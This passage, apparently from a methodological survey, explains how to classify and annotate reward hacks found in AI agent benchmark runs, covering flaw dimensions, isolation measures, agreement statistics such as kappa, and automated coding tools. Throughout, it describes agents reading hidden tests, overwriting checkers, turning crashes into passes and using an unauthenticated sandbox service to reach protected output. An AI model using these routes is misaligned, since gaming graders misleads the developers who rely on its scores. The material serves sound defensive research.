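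The unit of classification is the link, meaning one weakness that a path used. Zheng and colleagues put two failures in the same class only if they break the same boundary and need the same evidence and the same repair. A similar method of attack isn't enough. They call the resulting classes dimensions:

1. **Observation.** The model sees something that should be hidden, such as the answers.
2. **Authority.** The model changes something that only the verifier should control.
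3. **Handoff.** Something other than the permitted submission gets into the grading.
4. **Reward source.** The score comes from somewhere the model can write to.
5. **Failure handling.** A crash, timeout or skipped test counts as a pass.
6. **Release and reset.** Logs, feedback or files left over from an earlier run give the model something it should not have.
7. **Meaning.** The result passes every check but does not do what the task was for.

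Records from the host system can show whether a run broke any of the first six, but the seventh requires a judgement about what the task's designer wanted.

The dimensions came from attacks described in earlier publications rather than from these runs, so Glaser's objection applies to them. As a safeguard, annotators could leave an enabling condition unclassified, and they did so for 43 percent of paths.

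The mix of flaws varied by benchmark. Most flaws in Terminal-Bench 3 fell under dimensions 2 and 7, while those in SkillsBench were split between 1 and 7. Nearly all the flaws in ClawsBench fell under dimension 1, and its twelve tasks were all variants of one family of environments. A ranking of flaws from any one benchmark would mostly reflect how its builders packaged the tasks.

In 110 of the 419 paths, the first link differed from the last, and in 106 of those the two belonged to different dimensions. In the most common pattern, with 24 cases, the agent took control of something the verifier trusted and then used it as the source of the reward. In another 21 cases, control of something trusted led to a failure that counted as a pass. Among the 110 paths, observation was usually the first link, appearing first 69 times and last only 4 times. The last link was usually reward source or failure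 handling, which together appeared last 77 times and first 5 times.

A path can start long before the exploit appears in the log. The enabling conditions existed before the run began, and agents started exploring early but typically made their first attempt only after the halfway point. An analyst who reads only the lines around the exploit may miss how the agent found the weakness.

Zheng and colleagues also considered six isolation measures and worked out which of the 178 task packages with exploits each one would have protected. They analyzed each dimension separately and counted a package as protected only if the measure would have blocked every recorded route in that dimension.

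| Measure, used alone | Exposed packages it would have protected |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the verifier | 82–95% in dimensions 1 to 4 |
| Hiding verifier files until grading | Most of the same benefit for dimension 1 |
| Read-only task files | About a third in dimension 2 |
| Running the agent as an unprivileged user | About half in dimensions 1 and 2 |
| Restricting system calls and special privileges | 2% |
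| Blocking network access | 2% |

The separate environment was also the only measure that removed any exposure in dimensions 3, 4 and 6. None of the six measures helped with dimensions 5 and 7, which depend on how the verifier interprets a result, not on who can reach it. The researchers traced recorded exploits and did not rerun the agents, so the figures can't show whether an agent would have found another way in.

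These results also show how well the dimensions fit the rule behind them. Read-only files would have closed only a third of the exposure in dimension 2, because the other routes went through altered packages, running services or the submission itself. A developer who moves the verifier to its own environment can treat the dimension as close to a single flaw, but one who makes smaller repairs has several flaws to fix. Dimension 7 fits the rule least well, since a better success criterion for one task usually doesn't help with the next.

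### One label or several

Suppose a model replaces a tool that the tests depend on, the tests crash, and the verifier counts the crash as a pass. This exploit relied on both a writable checker and poor failure handling, so repairing either would have stopped it. An analyst who could assign only one label would probably choose the writable checker because it came first. The failure handling would then not be counted, although repairing it would also have stopped E6 and E7.

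Zheng and colleagues found that 38 task packages had exposure in the reward-source dimension, but only nine exploit paths began there. A team that counted only the first link in each path would have ranked that dimension near the bottom of its repair list.

It therefore makes sense to record every link in order. If a table must count each path only once, the team can use the first enabling condition. To plan repairs, the team should use all the links and note that the percentages add up to more than 100.

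An analyst should assign two labels only when the path needed both flaws, meaning that repairing either one alone would have stopped it. If the analyst can't tell whether E1 succeeded because of a writable test file or because of weak tests, they should record that uncertainty in the memo rather than assign both labels. Labels also have to describe the same kind of thing. Those in Terminal Wrench overlap partly because some describe the solution and others describe the model's account of itself.

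### How fine the categories should be

Broad categories are easier to get right than specific ones. Zheng and colleagues built a scanner that read only the task files and tried to predict the links that annotators had found in the runs. Over five attempts on Terminal-Bench 3, it found the right dimension for 80 percent of the links but the specific channel for only 43 percent. The figures were 93 and 67 percent on SkillsBench, and 100 and 78 percent on ClawsBench.

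A dimension alone is too broad to show a developer what to fix, though. "The model can see something hidden" might refer to an answer file, the repository's history or a public website, and each needs a different fix. Narrower categories make the fix clearer, but each has fewer examples. If a codebook divides 60 hacks into 30 categories, the average category has two, which is too few to show where its boundaries lie.

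Two levels of categories solve most of this. The upper level can group codes by the boundary that the exploit crossed, and the lower level by the specific channel it used. At the lower level, the analyst should split a category when a developer could repair one case and leave another open, and merge two categories when one realistic repair would close both. By that test, E1 and E2 need subtypes, but E6 and E7 don't.

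The entry should also record who can repair the flaw. In one SkillsBench run that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent couldn't write to a protected output folder, so it had the sandbox's management service, which accepted its requests without authentication, put the answer there. The verifier rejected the result and the run received zero reward, so it is unknown whether this route could have changed a reward. The service appears in none of the task's files, so task authors could check all their packages without finding the weakness. Every benchmark on the same sandbox configuration has it, and only the people who run the sandbox can repair it.

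## How well do annotators agree, and what does agreement show?

A developer can rely on a codebook only if people who did not write it assign the same labels when they use it. The team therefore measures how often two annotators agree when they code the same episodes independently. Published studies report fairly high agreement on whether a reward hack occurred and what kind it was, but they give no agreement figure for the flaw behind the hack, which the developer has to repair.

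### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of episodes that get the same label from both annotators. That share can be high for a trivial reason. If hacks are rare, two people who barely read the logs and nearly always answer "honest" will agree on nearly every episode. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

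Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels, and $p_e$ is the share expected to match if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa equals 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators, A and B, sort 100 episodes into hacks and honest attempts, once from a sample where hacks are common and once from a sample where they are rare:

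| Sample | Both say hack | Only A says hack | Only B says hack | Both say honest | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hacks common | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 90% | 50.5% | 0.80 |
| Hacks rare | 2 | 5 | 5 | 88 | 90% | 87.0% | 0.23 |

Where hacks are common, each annotator labels 45 episodes as hacks, so chance agreement is $p_e = 0.45^2 + 0.55^2 = 0.505$ and kappa is $0.395/0.495$, or 0.80. Where hacks are rare, each annotator labels seven episodes as hacks, so $p_e = 0.07^2 + 0.93^2 = 0.870$ and kappa is $0.030/0.130$, or 0.23.

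Kappa depends on how common hacks are, even when annotators are equally accurate. If two annotators each label 95 percent of hacks and 95 percent of honest episodes correctly, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 90.5 percent of episodes however common hacks are. Their kappa will be 0.81 if half the episodes are hacks, but 0.25 if 2 percent are. This drop reflects a real problem, although some statisticians regard it as a defect of kappa. When only 2 percent of episodes are hacks, nearly three quarters of the episodes each annotator labels as hacks are honest.

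A team can't assume that a kappa from a sample full of suspicious episodes holds for the whole log. It should report one kappa for the episodes that a detector flagged and another for those sampled at random.

Kappa also needs a confidence interval. The usual large-sample formula gives 0.68 to 0.92 for the sample with common hacks and −0.09 to 0.56 for the one with rare hacks, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the 12 episodes that at least one annotator called a hack. Even these intervals are too narrow if the sample contains many attempts at the same task, because an annotator who misreads one attempt will probably misread the others. Resampling whole tasks instead of single episodes gives an interval that accounts for this.

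Cohen's kappa compares exactly two annotators. For three or more, a team can use Fleiss's kappa, which counts the pairs of annotators who agree on each episode. If three annotators split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the episode's agreement is one third. Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of labels for every episode.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible than Cohen's kappa because it allows for missing labels and lets the team decide how far apart two answers are. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An adjustable distance helps when an exploit path relied on several flaws. Suppose one annotator records a writable checker and a failure scored as a pass, and the other records only the writable checker. Cohen's kappa, applied to the whole answer, counts this as complete disagreement. Alpha can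 use the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared labels divided by the number that either annotator used. Here the distance is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$, so the two answers count as half a disagreement. A simpler alternative is to calculate a separate yes-or-no kappa for each category.

### Rare categories need their own figures

Separate figures are useful even when each path gets only one label. In this invented example, two annotators, A and B, sort 100 exploit paths into the four flaw categories from the earlier codebook. The rows are A's labels and the columns are B's.

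| | Writable checker | Exposed answers | Failure scored as a pass | Weak tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Writable checker** | 38 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Exposed answers** | 0 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| **Failure scored as a pass** | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Weak tests** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 |

Overall kappa is 0.81, which most researchers would accept. By label, kappa is 0.82 for writable checkers, 0.91 for exposed answers, 0.86 for weak tests and 0.35 for failures scored as a pass. Annotator A used that last label eight times and annotator B seven times, but they agreed on it only three times. The 95 percent interval for its kappa runs from 0.02 to 0.68, so the team has little idea how many such flaws it has.

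A table like this, called a confusion matrix, also shows which definition to rewrite. Nine of the 13 disagreements are between writable checkers and failures scored as a pass. The codebook tried to settle that boundary with a rule for cases like E6, where the model's program exits before the tests run, but the annotators evidently read the rule differently.

Shihab and colleagues report a single kappa of 0.847 for all 2,156 episodes their experts labelled, about 459 of which were hacked. Three of the six categories (reward tampering, exploitation patterns and wireheading) make up about a tenth of the hacks, or 47 episodes. The annotators could have disagreed about most of those without much effect on the overall kappa. Fewer than 4 percent of the hacks, at most 18 episodes, were of critical severity, so agreement on the most serious cases is unknown.

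### Four questions behind one figure

Annotators can agree that an episode contains a hack but disagree about how to describe it. In E4, one of the eight invented episodes, the model opened a file of expected outputs at step 6 and at step 11 submitted a program that returned them. Two annotators might both call this a hack but disagree about whether it began at step 6 or step 11, whether the exploit was copying answers or hard-coding, and whether the flaw was the exposed file or the weak tests. A team needs separate agreement figures for whether a hack occurred, where it begins and ends, which exploit it was and which flaw allowed it.

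An audit by Jiang and colleagues found high agreement on the first question, whether a shortcut was present. One annotator, with help from a language model but without seeing the existing labels, labelled 305 of their coding episodes. The annotator's labels matched the final ones in 97.0 percent of episodes (kappa 0.94). A developer who wanted the total number of hacks could use either set of labels, but this figure doesn't measure agreement on the kind of shortcut. The percentage and kappa together imply a chance agreement of about 50 percent, so roughly half of the audited episodes must have contained shortcuts, compared with a fifth of the test set they came from.

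Annotators may find it hardest to agree on where a hack starts. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied failed bug fixes, not reward hacks. A software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 read the same 30 failed runs under the same instructions and marked the first mistake in each. They gave exactly the same answer for 15 of them.

Annotators may disagree about "where it went wrong" partly because the phrase can refer to several different steps. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, had annotators mark three steps in each failed command-line run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. In one example these are steps 4, 7 and 14. Across the runs, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median first visible sign at about step 16. Two annotators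 with different definitions in mind could therefore choose steps far apart even if both read the log correctly.

For hacks, the codebook has to define which step counts as the start. The test suggested earlier picks the first action without which the exploit would not have earned the reward, which is step 6 in E4. *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers failures of coding agents, has annotators mark a step only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is still exploring. Under that rule, the start of E4 might be step 11. Either rule could work, but annotators using different rules will disagree on many episodes. The team should also account for the distance between answers, because kappa treats step 6 against step 7 as just as bad as step 6 against step 60. Alpha can use the number of steps between two answers as its distance.

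Zheng and colleagues promise to report how often BenchShield's three annotators agreed before resolving their disagreements, but no figure appears in the paper's text or appendices. The appendices do describe the evidence behind the final labels. A transcript shows what the agent attempted, the grader's source code shows which attempts could affect the score, the outcome record shows whether one did, and the task's configuration shows whether the environment made it possible. Annotators need the same records before a team can compare their labels, because otherwise they may disagree about a flaw only because one of them read the grader's code.

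### What the published figures measure

Two studies of ordinary agent behaviour, one by Zhao and colleagues and one by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describe their annotation more fully than the reward-hacking papers do. The second, *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, covers 200 runs in which agents searched software for security vulnerabilities. It assigns each of 32,924 turns one of nine codes for what the agent was doing, such as reading code or testing an input.

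| Study | Material | What annotators labelled | How they worked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Deshpande and colleagues (TRACE) | Synthetic coding episodes | Whether a hack is present | Three engineers, independently | 0.776 |
| Deshpande and colleagues (TRACE) | The same | Type of hack | The same | 0.820 |
| Shihab and colleagues | 2,156 training episodes | Hacks; unclear whether presence or category | Three experts, independently | 0.847 |
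| Jiang and colleagues | 305 elicited coding episodes | Whether a shortcut is present | One annotator, compared with the final labels | 0.94 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed command-line runs | Several key labels | Two annotators, finalising a model's draft | 0.78–0.94 |
| Lu, Chen and colleagues, pilot | All turns in 20 runs | Activity | Two authors, before discussion | 0.81 |
| Lu, Chen and colleagues, random turns | 200 turns | Activity | Two authors, after the labels were final | 0.83 |
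| Lu, Chen and colleagues, boundary cases | 100 turns | Activity | The same | 0.85 |

The TRACE figures are hard to interpret. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and the paper does not explain how it applied the statistic to three. Its table gives 0.820 as the agreement on type, but according to a note to the table, kappa refers to the yes-or-no label. The main text cites 0.82 next to the share of episodes that the engineers accepted, about 81 percent. An acceptance rate does not measure agreement, since three engineers could each accept 81 percent of the episodes and reject different ones.

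Kappa was higher for the type of hack (0.820) than for its presence (0.776), but the engineers could still have disagreed more often about type, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Roughly half of the TRACE episodes contain a hack, so chance agreement on presence is about 50 percent, and a kappa of 0.776 corresponds to 89 percent raw agreement. If the types were ten equally common groups, chance agreement would be only 10 percent, and a kappa of 0.820 would correspond to 84 percent raw agreement. The real calculation must have been more complicated, because about 39 percent of the episodes have several types.

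Shihab and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa for three experts without saying how they calculated it. If it is an average over pairs, two experts may have agreed almost perfectly and less well with the third. Publishing the three pairwise figures would show whether this happened.

### What raises agreement without improving the codebook

Annotators who start from the same draft will agree more. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence for each run, and two people independently reviewed the whole run and finalised every label. Using drafts is understandable, because the full set of successful and failed runs contained more than 63,000 steps. But if both people accept the same wrong suggestion, the calculation counts that as agreement. The agreement of 0.78 to 0.94 therefore measures how consistently people correct Claude's drafts. The team could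 easily estimate the effect by having the annotators label some of the runs without a draft. BenchShield's annotators may have had a similar problem, because the person who contributed each run proposed a label before the annotators reviewed it.

Discussion before scoring has the same effect. When Shihab and colleagues asked a separate panel to define the true objective of each environment, they required a kappa above 0.7 before accepting a consensus. A team that keeps talking until kappa passes a threshold will always have a passing kappa to report, so the figure no longer tests anything, although the threshold is a sensible rule for ending a discussion. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts independently labelled 50 of 800 research runs, then added, merged and clarified categories until they agreed. Their consensus shows that those three people could settle those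 50 runs, but a fourth person might still apply the finished definitions differently.

Broader categories also raise agreement, even when annotators read the logs no more carefully. In the invented confusion matrix, merging writable checkers with failures scored as a pass raises kappa from 0.81 to 0.93, but the developer can no longer tell from the merged label whether to protect the tests or to change how the verifier treats a crash.

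A team can raise agreement by removing the episodes that people dispute. Deshpande and colleagues dropped episodes that their engineers rejected and episodes with high disagreement about realism. They don't say whether they calculated kappa before or after removing them. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use agents, discards runs with residual quality problems rather than forcing a label on them. It also filters out runs with network failures or frozen executions before labeling, so that a failing verdict reflects the agent's work and not a broken environment. That filter makes sense for testing judges, but in a study of environment flaws it would remove some of the evidence needed for the taxonomy, such as frozen runs that earned full reward.

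### Testing a codebook on new episodes

Lu, Chen and colleagues used a procedure that avoids most of these problems. Two authors independently labelled every turn in the 20 pilot runs and calculated kappa before discussing their differences. They then revised the definitions and wrote a script to label all 200 runs by rule. A language model checked the script's output and found that the script often mislabelled turns as general code reading when the agent was reading code to test a specific idea about a vulnerability. Correcting this and a few smaller errors changed 9.5 percent of the labels and raised the share of tokens labelled as reasoning about vulnerabilities from 4.8 to 17.3 percent.

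The pilot kappa of 0.81 did not reveal that error because it measured agreement between two people, not between people and the script. The team therefore froze the labels and tested them. Two authors independently labelled 200 random turns and another 100 from the boundary that had caused the error, all from runs outside the pilot, without seeing the script's labels. The script matched their agreed answer for 94 percent of the random turns and 96 percent of the boundary cases. Kappa between the two people was slightly higher on the boundary cases, but the samples are too small for the difference to mean much.

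The test still had some weaknesses. The annotators had also written the study, so an outsider might have agreed with them less. The test turns came from runs that the language model had reviewed while the team was revising the rules, so they weren't entirely new. Only one author coded why the 67 unsuccessful runs failed, so there is no agreement figure for that part of the study, which is the most similar to diagnosing an environment flaw.

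A team building a taxonomy of flaws could follow the same order and tighten some of the steps:

1. **Pilot.** Two annotators independently code the same exploit paths from the same records. They also note which answers they are unsure of, as the three annotators did in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (2025).
2. **Revise.** The annotators discuss every disagreement and rewrite the definitions that caused it.
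3. **Freeze.** Nobody changes the codebook until the test is over.
4. **Test.** The annotators code paths from tasks that played no part in the pilot. At least one of them should not have helped to write the codebook. The sample should be partly random, with extra examples of the rare categories.
5. **Score.** The team calculates agreement on each of the four questions, with intervals, before anyone discusses the answers.
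6. **Adjudicate.** A further reviewer settles the remaining disagreements. *TrajAudit* uses a third expert for this. In *OSReward*, two senior reviewers examine each disputed run together and do not simply take a majority vote.
7. **Publish.** The team releases the confusion matrix from before adjudication, so that readers can calculate whatever figure they prefer.

If the test goes badly, the team can revise the codebook again, but it then needs new test episodes because the old test set has become part of the pilot. Some categories may never reach high agreement. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found that failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the written report, were easier to settle than failures of the agent's judgement about its own work. It keeps its categories for depth of thinking and adaptability but treats them as lower-confidence throughout. A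 codebook of flaws could mark uncertain categories in the same way.

### Checking labels against a known answer

Annotators can agree and both be wrong. Shen and colleagues tested labels by restoring an agent to the state it had reached at a given step, letting it continue many times, and counting how often it succeeded. If the agent lost the task at the step an annotator marked, its success rate should fall there. They found no fall at five of the ten labels they tested from the engineer, or at nine of the twelve they tested from Claude Opus 5.5. Those labels may still be right, because a step can be a real mistake that the agent usually recovers from or would have made later anyway. But a developer would have learned little about where these runs failed from two annotators agreeing. Fu and colleagues likewise warn that agreement among model judges is not evidence that any of them is accurate.

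Another way to check labels is to plant a hack whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines each planted hack as a function that returns 1 if the agent's action triggers it and 0 otherwise, so the label requires no judgement. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied this to the 89 tasks of a command-line benchmark. They gave each task an "admin" folder containing its reference solution and tests, and added a program that records every attempt to read or write those files. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions. Of the 2,183 runs that finished, 359 (16.4 percent) triggered at least one of the two hacks. Agents opened the tests in 339 runs and the solution in 222.

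These runs could be used to test annotators, although Roth and colleagues did not use them that way. A team could remove the records of file access, give annotators the transcripts, and compare their answers with what the program recorded. The answers to all four questions are known. The program logged whether the agent opened a planted file, when it did so, and whether the file held the solution or the tests, and the flaw is the folder that the researchers added. This would measure how many known hacks annotators miss.

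Comparing annotators' reports with the flags would be less informative about false alarms. The researchers describe their method as sound but not complete, meaning that every flag corresponds to a real access, but an agent may also hack the task in a way that nobody planted. If an annotator reports a hack in an unflagged run, somebody has to read that run before counting the report as an error.

Opening a file is also not quite the same as hacking. Roth and colleagues say the note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. In one run without any warning in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had done so, and offered to redo the task without them. In another, GLM-5.2 had instructions not to read the folder's contents, but reasoned that running the scripts inside might still be allowed. An annotator who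 disagreed with the program about such runs might be correctly applying a different definition. The team would have to tell annotators whether the exam is about access or unearned reward.

A bigger limitation is that planted flaws cover only what somebody thought to plant. Both hacks in this benchmark involve exposed answers, so even a perfect score would not measure how well annotators recognise a writable checker or a crash scored as a pass. Both hacks are probably also easy to spot. When the prompt gave only a general warning against hacking, half of the agents that opened the folder did so in the first quarter of the run, while the median first exploit attempt in BenchShield's runs came 60 percent of the way through. Annotators would also soon learn to search for the word "admin". It would be better to plant several kinds of flaw under different names and mix those episodes with ordinary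 ones, though the test still couldn't show whether the codebook is missing a category.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) gets a known answer without planted files, using a simulator in which an agent works through a list of orders and is scored on the share of listed orders it has completed. A program replays the recorded actions, confirms that they lead to the same final state, then undoes a suspected exploit and recalculates the score. Suppose the agent has four orders, completes two and deletes one of the others from the list. Its score is two out of three, or 67 percent. Restoring the deleted order lowers the score to 50 percent, so the deletion counts as a successful exploit. If the score had not changed, the program would have recorded only an attempt. Few environments are simple enough to replay this exactly, but where replay is possible, it shows whether the exploit affected the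 reward, which a record of file access can't show.

### Should interpretive coding be scored at all?

Some qualitative researchers reject agreement statistics. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed a widely used method called reflexive thematic analysis, argue that coding is interpretation and that what each analyst brings to the material is a resource. In their view, a high kappa may only mean that a team has trained two people to read the same way. Measuring agreement can also push a team towards shallow codes, since people agree most easily about what is obvious. If one analyst attributes E7, the empty submission that earned full reward, to running out of time and another attributes it to a flawed verifier, the team gains by keeping both readings.

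That argument is persuasive for open coding, when the team is still looking for ideas. A code that only one analyst thought of may turn out to be the category the taxonomy was missing, and calculating kappa on the first labels would discourage analysts from proposing such codes.

The case against measuring agreement is much weaker once the team has a codebook. Other people will then use the categories to count flaws, compare training runs and choose repairs, and the counts are unreliable if they depend on who did the counting. Unlike most interpretations of an interview, claims about flaws can also be tested. If two annotators disagree about whether E1 earned its reward because the model could edit the tests, the team can check by grading the same program with clean tests.

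A few disagreements are still matters of interpretation, mostly about what the task's designer wanted. For example, when a model used a chess engine in a game meant to test its own ability, replaying the episode could not settle whether that broke the rules. If annotators keep disagreeing about such a task, training them more won't help much. The team should ask the designer what was intended, then rewrite the task's instructions to make the rule clear to later models.

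## Can language models do the coding?

Language models can read far more episodes than people can, and they often propose sensible categories. They are less dependable at spotting hacks that depend on context, and different models tend to miss the same ones.

Coding includes discovery, which means reading episodes without a list of categories and proposing some, and application, which means assigning labels from a finished codebook. A model may be better at one than the other. Mistakes in application are easier to catch because a person can check a sample of the labels, whereas a category the model overlooks during discovery leaves no label to check.

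### How AutoTraceGT builds a codebook

The most complete automated system for discovery is AutoTraceGT, which Lu and colleagues released in August 2026. It divides the work of grounded theory among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

1. **Open coding.** The first agent reads one episode in chunks of 50 messages, carrying a short memo from each chunk to the next. For each stretch of behaviour it records a short code, the step numbers, a verbatim quotation and a note on anything uncertain.
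2. **Axial coding.** The second agent takes the codes from a batch of 30 episodes and groups them into categories. It gives each category a definition and a list of member codes, and describes how the categories are related. Codes that fit nowhere go on a separate list.
3. **Codebook management.** The third agent compares the new categories with the existing codebook. It adds, merges, splits or flags categories and logs a reason for each change. The system stops once two batches in a row have added few new categories.
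4. **Theoretical coding.** The last agent reads only the finished codebook and the log of changes. It picks a central category and writes an account of why episodes succeed or fail.

The log of changes makes the result easier to audit. In one run on software-engineering episodes, the category "edit application errors" grew from nine supporting examples to 84 by the tenth version of the codebook. The third agent merged ten later proposals into it over those versions, and a reviewer can check each merge against the reason recorded in the log.

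Anyone using the system on reward hacks would have to change some of its instructions. The open-coding prompt rules out labels that only describe an action, so "re-examines same ground without advancing" is acceptable but "requests directory listing repeatedly" is not. That makes sense for a study of how agents behave, but it would also exclude "replaces assertion in test file", and a more abstract label would probably leave out the test file.

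The system also records whether each category occurs in successful episodes, failed ones or both. It takes the outcome from the environment, so a hacked episode would count as a success, and the final account might describe test tampering as good practice. The analyst would need to supply a more reliable measure of success, such as results from hidden tests.

A third instruction tells the codebook manager to merge a category into an existing one whenever the two are compatible. When Lu and colleagues gave adding and merging equal weight in one test, the codebook grew from 20 categories to 26. For environment flaws, the manager should merge two categories only if one repair would fix both.

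### What it found and what it missed

Lu and colleagues checked the codebooks against experts' lists of ordinary failures on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), GAIA (questions that often require web research), and WebShop (purchases from an online shop).

| | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human categories | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| AutoTraceGT categories | 20 | 17 | 13 |
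| Human categories recovered | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| AutoTraceGT categories with a human match | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Episodes whose human explanation matched a category | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
| Human categories recovered by a single pass | 60.0% | 54.5% | 63.6% |

In the single pass, the same model read as many episodes as would fit in its context window and then wrote a codebook. It recovered 15 to 27 percentage points more of the human categories when it worked through the episodes in batches.

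These percentages are best treated as approximate. The abstract gives the range of recovery as 73 to 91 percent and the conclusion gives 74 to 91, but they differ only in how they round 73.7. Some percentages also don't match the counts, which is harder to explain. Eight of GAIA's 11 human categories would be 72.7 percent and nine would be 81.8, so no whole number of categories gives 73.7. The number of logged episodes is also unclear. The main text describes experts coding about 500 episodes per benchmark, while the appendix lists 100 from ALFWorld and 50 each from GAIA and WebShop.

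GPT-5 decided which categories matched. One useful test in its instructions was whether a fix for one failure would also address the other. Two graduate students independently judged 100 of the same pairs without seeing GPT-5's answers. Kappa was 0.74 between the two students, and 0.66 and 0.76 between each student and GPT-5. Where the students agreed with each other, they overturned seven of GPT-5's non-matches and only one of its matches, so the published coverage may be slightly too low.

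Seventeen AutoTraceGT categories had no counterpart among the human experts' categories. On ALFWorld, for example, agents sometimes chose no action when the task required one, while the experts' list had labels only for invalid and impossible actions. On WebShop, agents switched rapidly between turning pages and starting over without using what they had read. The experts had labelled this an inefficient plan, a label they also used for problems that need different remedies.

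The same two students judged all 17 categories to be real behaviours, and both considered 14 of them to be failures. But they read the system's memos alongside the excerpts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

The study doesn't show whether the human coders' categories that the language model missed were common or rare. This would matter a great deal for reward hacks, because a system that found 90 percent of the categories but missed the rare ones would be a poor guide to what the model being trained might exploit next.

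### Would another run give the same codebook?

Lu and colleagues tested four models on three larger sets of logs, covering customer service, web browsing and software engineering. For each combination of model and dataset, they ran the system three times on separate subsets of episodes. They converted each codebook into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Codebooks from repeat runs of the same combination had a median similarity of 0.93 (1 is the maximum), compared with 0.79 for those from different combinations.

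That is good evidence that the system picks up the same general themes each time, but the measure is too coarse to reveal a missing category. For example, the 20-category and 26-category codebooks scored 0.957 when compared with each other, higher than the average pair of repeat runs. A developer would care about the six extra categories if one of them described an unrepaired flaw.

When different models coded the same dataset, their codebooks also overlapped more than chance would predict, but all four models came from OpenAI. Lu and colleagues tried one model from another company, Gemini 3 Flash, on the software logs, and its codebooks had a median of 11 categories.

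The researchers also used the codebooks to predict failure. A model read the first half of each episode and recorded which categories were present and which occurred together. A standard classifier then used those records to predict the outcome.

On the web-browsing logs, GPT-5 distinguished failed episodes from successful ones with an AUC of 0.81 when it used a codebook, compared with 0.68 when it predicted the outcome directly after seeing a few examples. But on the software logs, its direct predictions beat those from any of the codebooks. On the customer-service logs, a simpler codebook that a model had drafted from a few examples predicted outcomes better than AutoTraceGT's for all four models. Combining the two codebooks usually worked best, which suggests that each contained something the other lacked. Prediction is weak evidence for a taxonomy of flaws, because a category can predict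 an outcome without identifying its cause.

The clearest advantage of using language models is their low cost. A complete codebook made with GPT-5-mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91. Lu and colleagues estimate that human coding would cost $3.33 per episode, assuming eight minutes of work at $25 an hour. At these prices, a team could afford to run the system many times with different models and prompts, and have people read anything that only one run found.

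### Models first, then people

People did more of the work in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which built a taxonomy of failures in "deep research" agents that search the web and write long reports. A model first wrote an analysis of what had gone wrong in each case. Five language models from different developers then did the open coding, starting from three example categories that the researchers supplied.

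The five models divided the same records into very different numbers of codes. On one set, Grok 4 produced 29 codes and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 477. On another, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each produced 17, while DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 197. The number of codes a model produces is therefore a poor measure of how many kinds of failure a log contains.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the codes to 51 by merging similar ones and discarding those that appeared too rarely. In a study of reward hacks, a rare code may be the only evidence of a flaw, so someone should read the episode it came from before discarding the code.

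People joined at the axial stage, which took three rounds. In each round, three experts independently labelled a sample of 24 or 54 records, then spent about five hours settling disagreements and refining the definitions. The final taxonomy has 14 categories in three groups: reasoning, retrieval and generation.

Zhang and colleagues compared labels from human experts with those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using reports by two agents that weren't used to build the categories. Average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for the other. Within the three groups, alpha ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. These figures measure agreement between people and the model, so they don't show whether the model agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other.

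Both projects had a predecessor that people coded by hand. MAST (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies failures in systems where several language-model agents work together. According to a summary in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), expert annotators guided the analysis of 150 logged runs and reached a kappa of 0.88. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups, and its dataset has more than 1,600 annotated runs.

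The studies used different logs, categories and statistics, so MAST's higher agreement isn't evidence that people code better than models. The taxonomies also aren't fully independent, because Zhang and colleagues drew partly on MAST when choosing their three example categories. A fairer test would have a human team and a set of models code the same reward-hacking logs, then have a third group check which proposed flaws were real.

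### Finding hacks with a definition in hand

Deshpande and colleagues tested how well six models could find the hacks in their synthetic TRACE episodes. The models got a definition of reward hacking and a few examples, but not the taxonomy. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged episodes one at a time and 63 percent when it compared them in groups.

The 63 percent is a macro F1 score, although the paper describes it as the share of hacks detected. Macro F1 averages two F1 scores, one for identifying hacked episodes and one for identifying honest ones. A model that labelled every TRACE episode honest would score about 33 percent, so 45 percent is a poor result. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged episodes one at a time, it never labelled an honest episode as hacked, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it could compare ten episodes at once.

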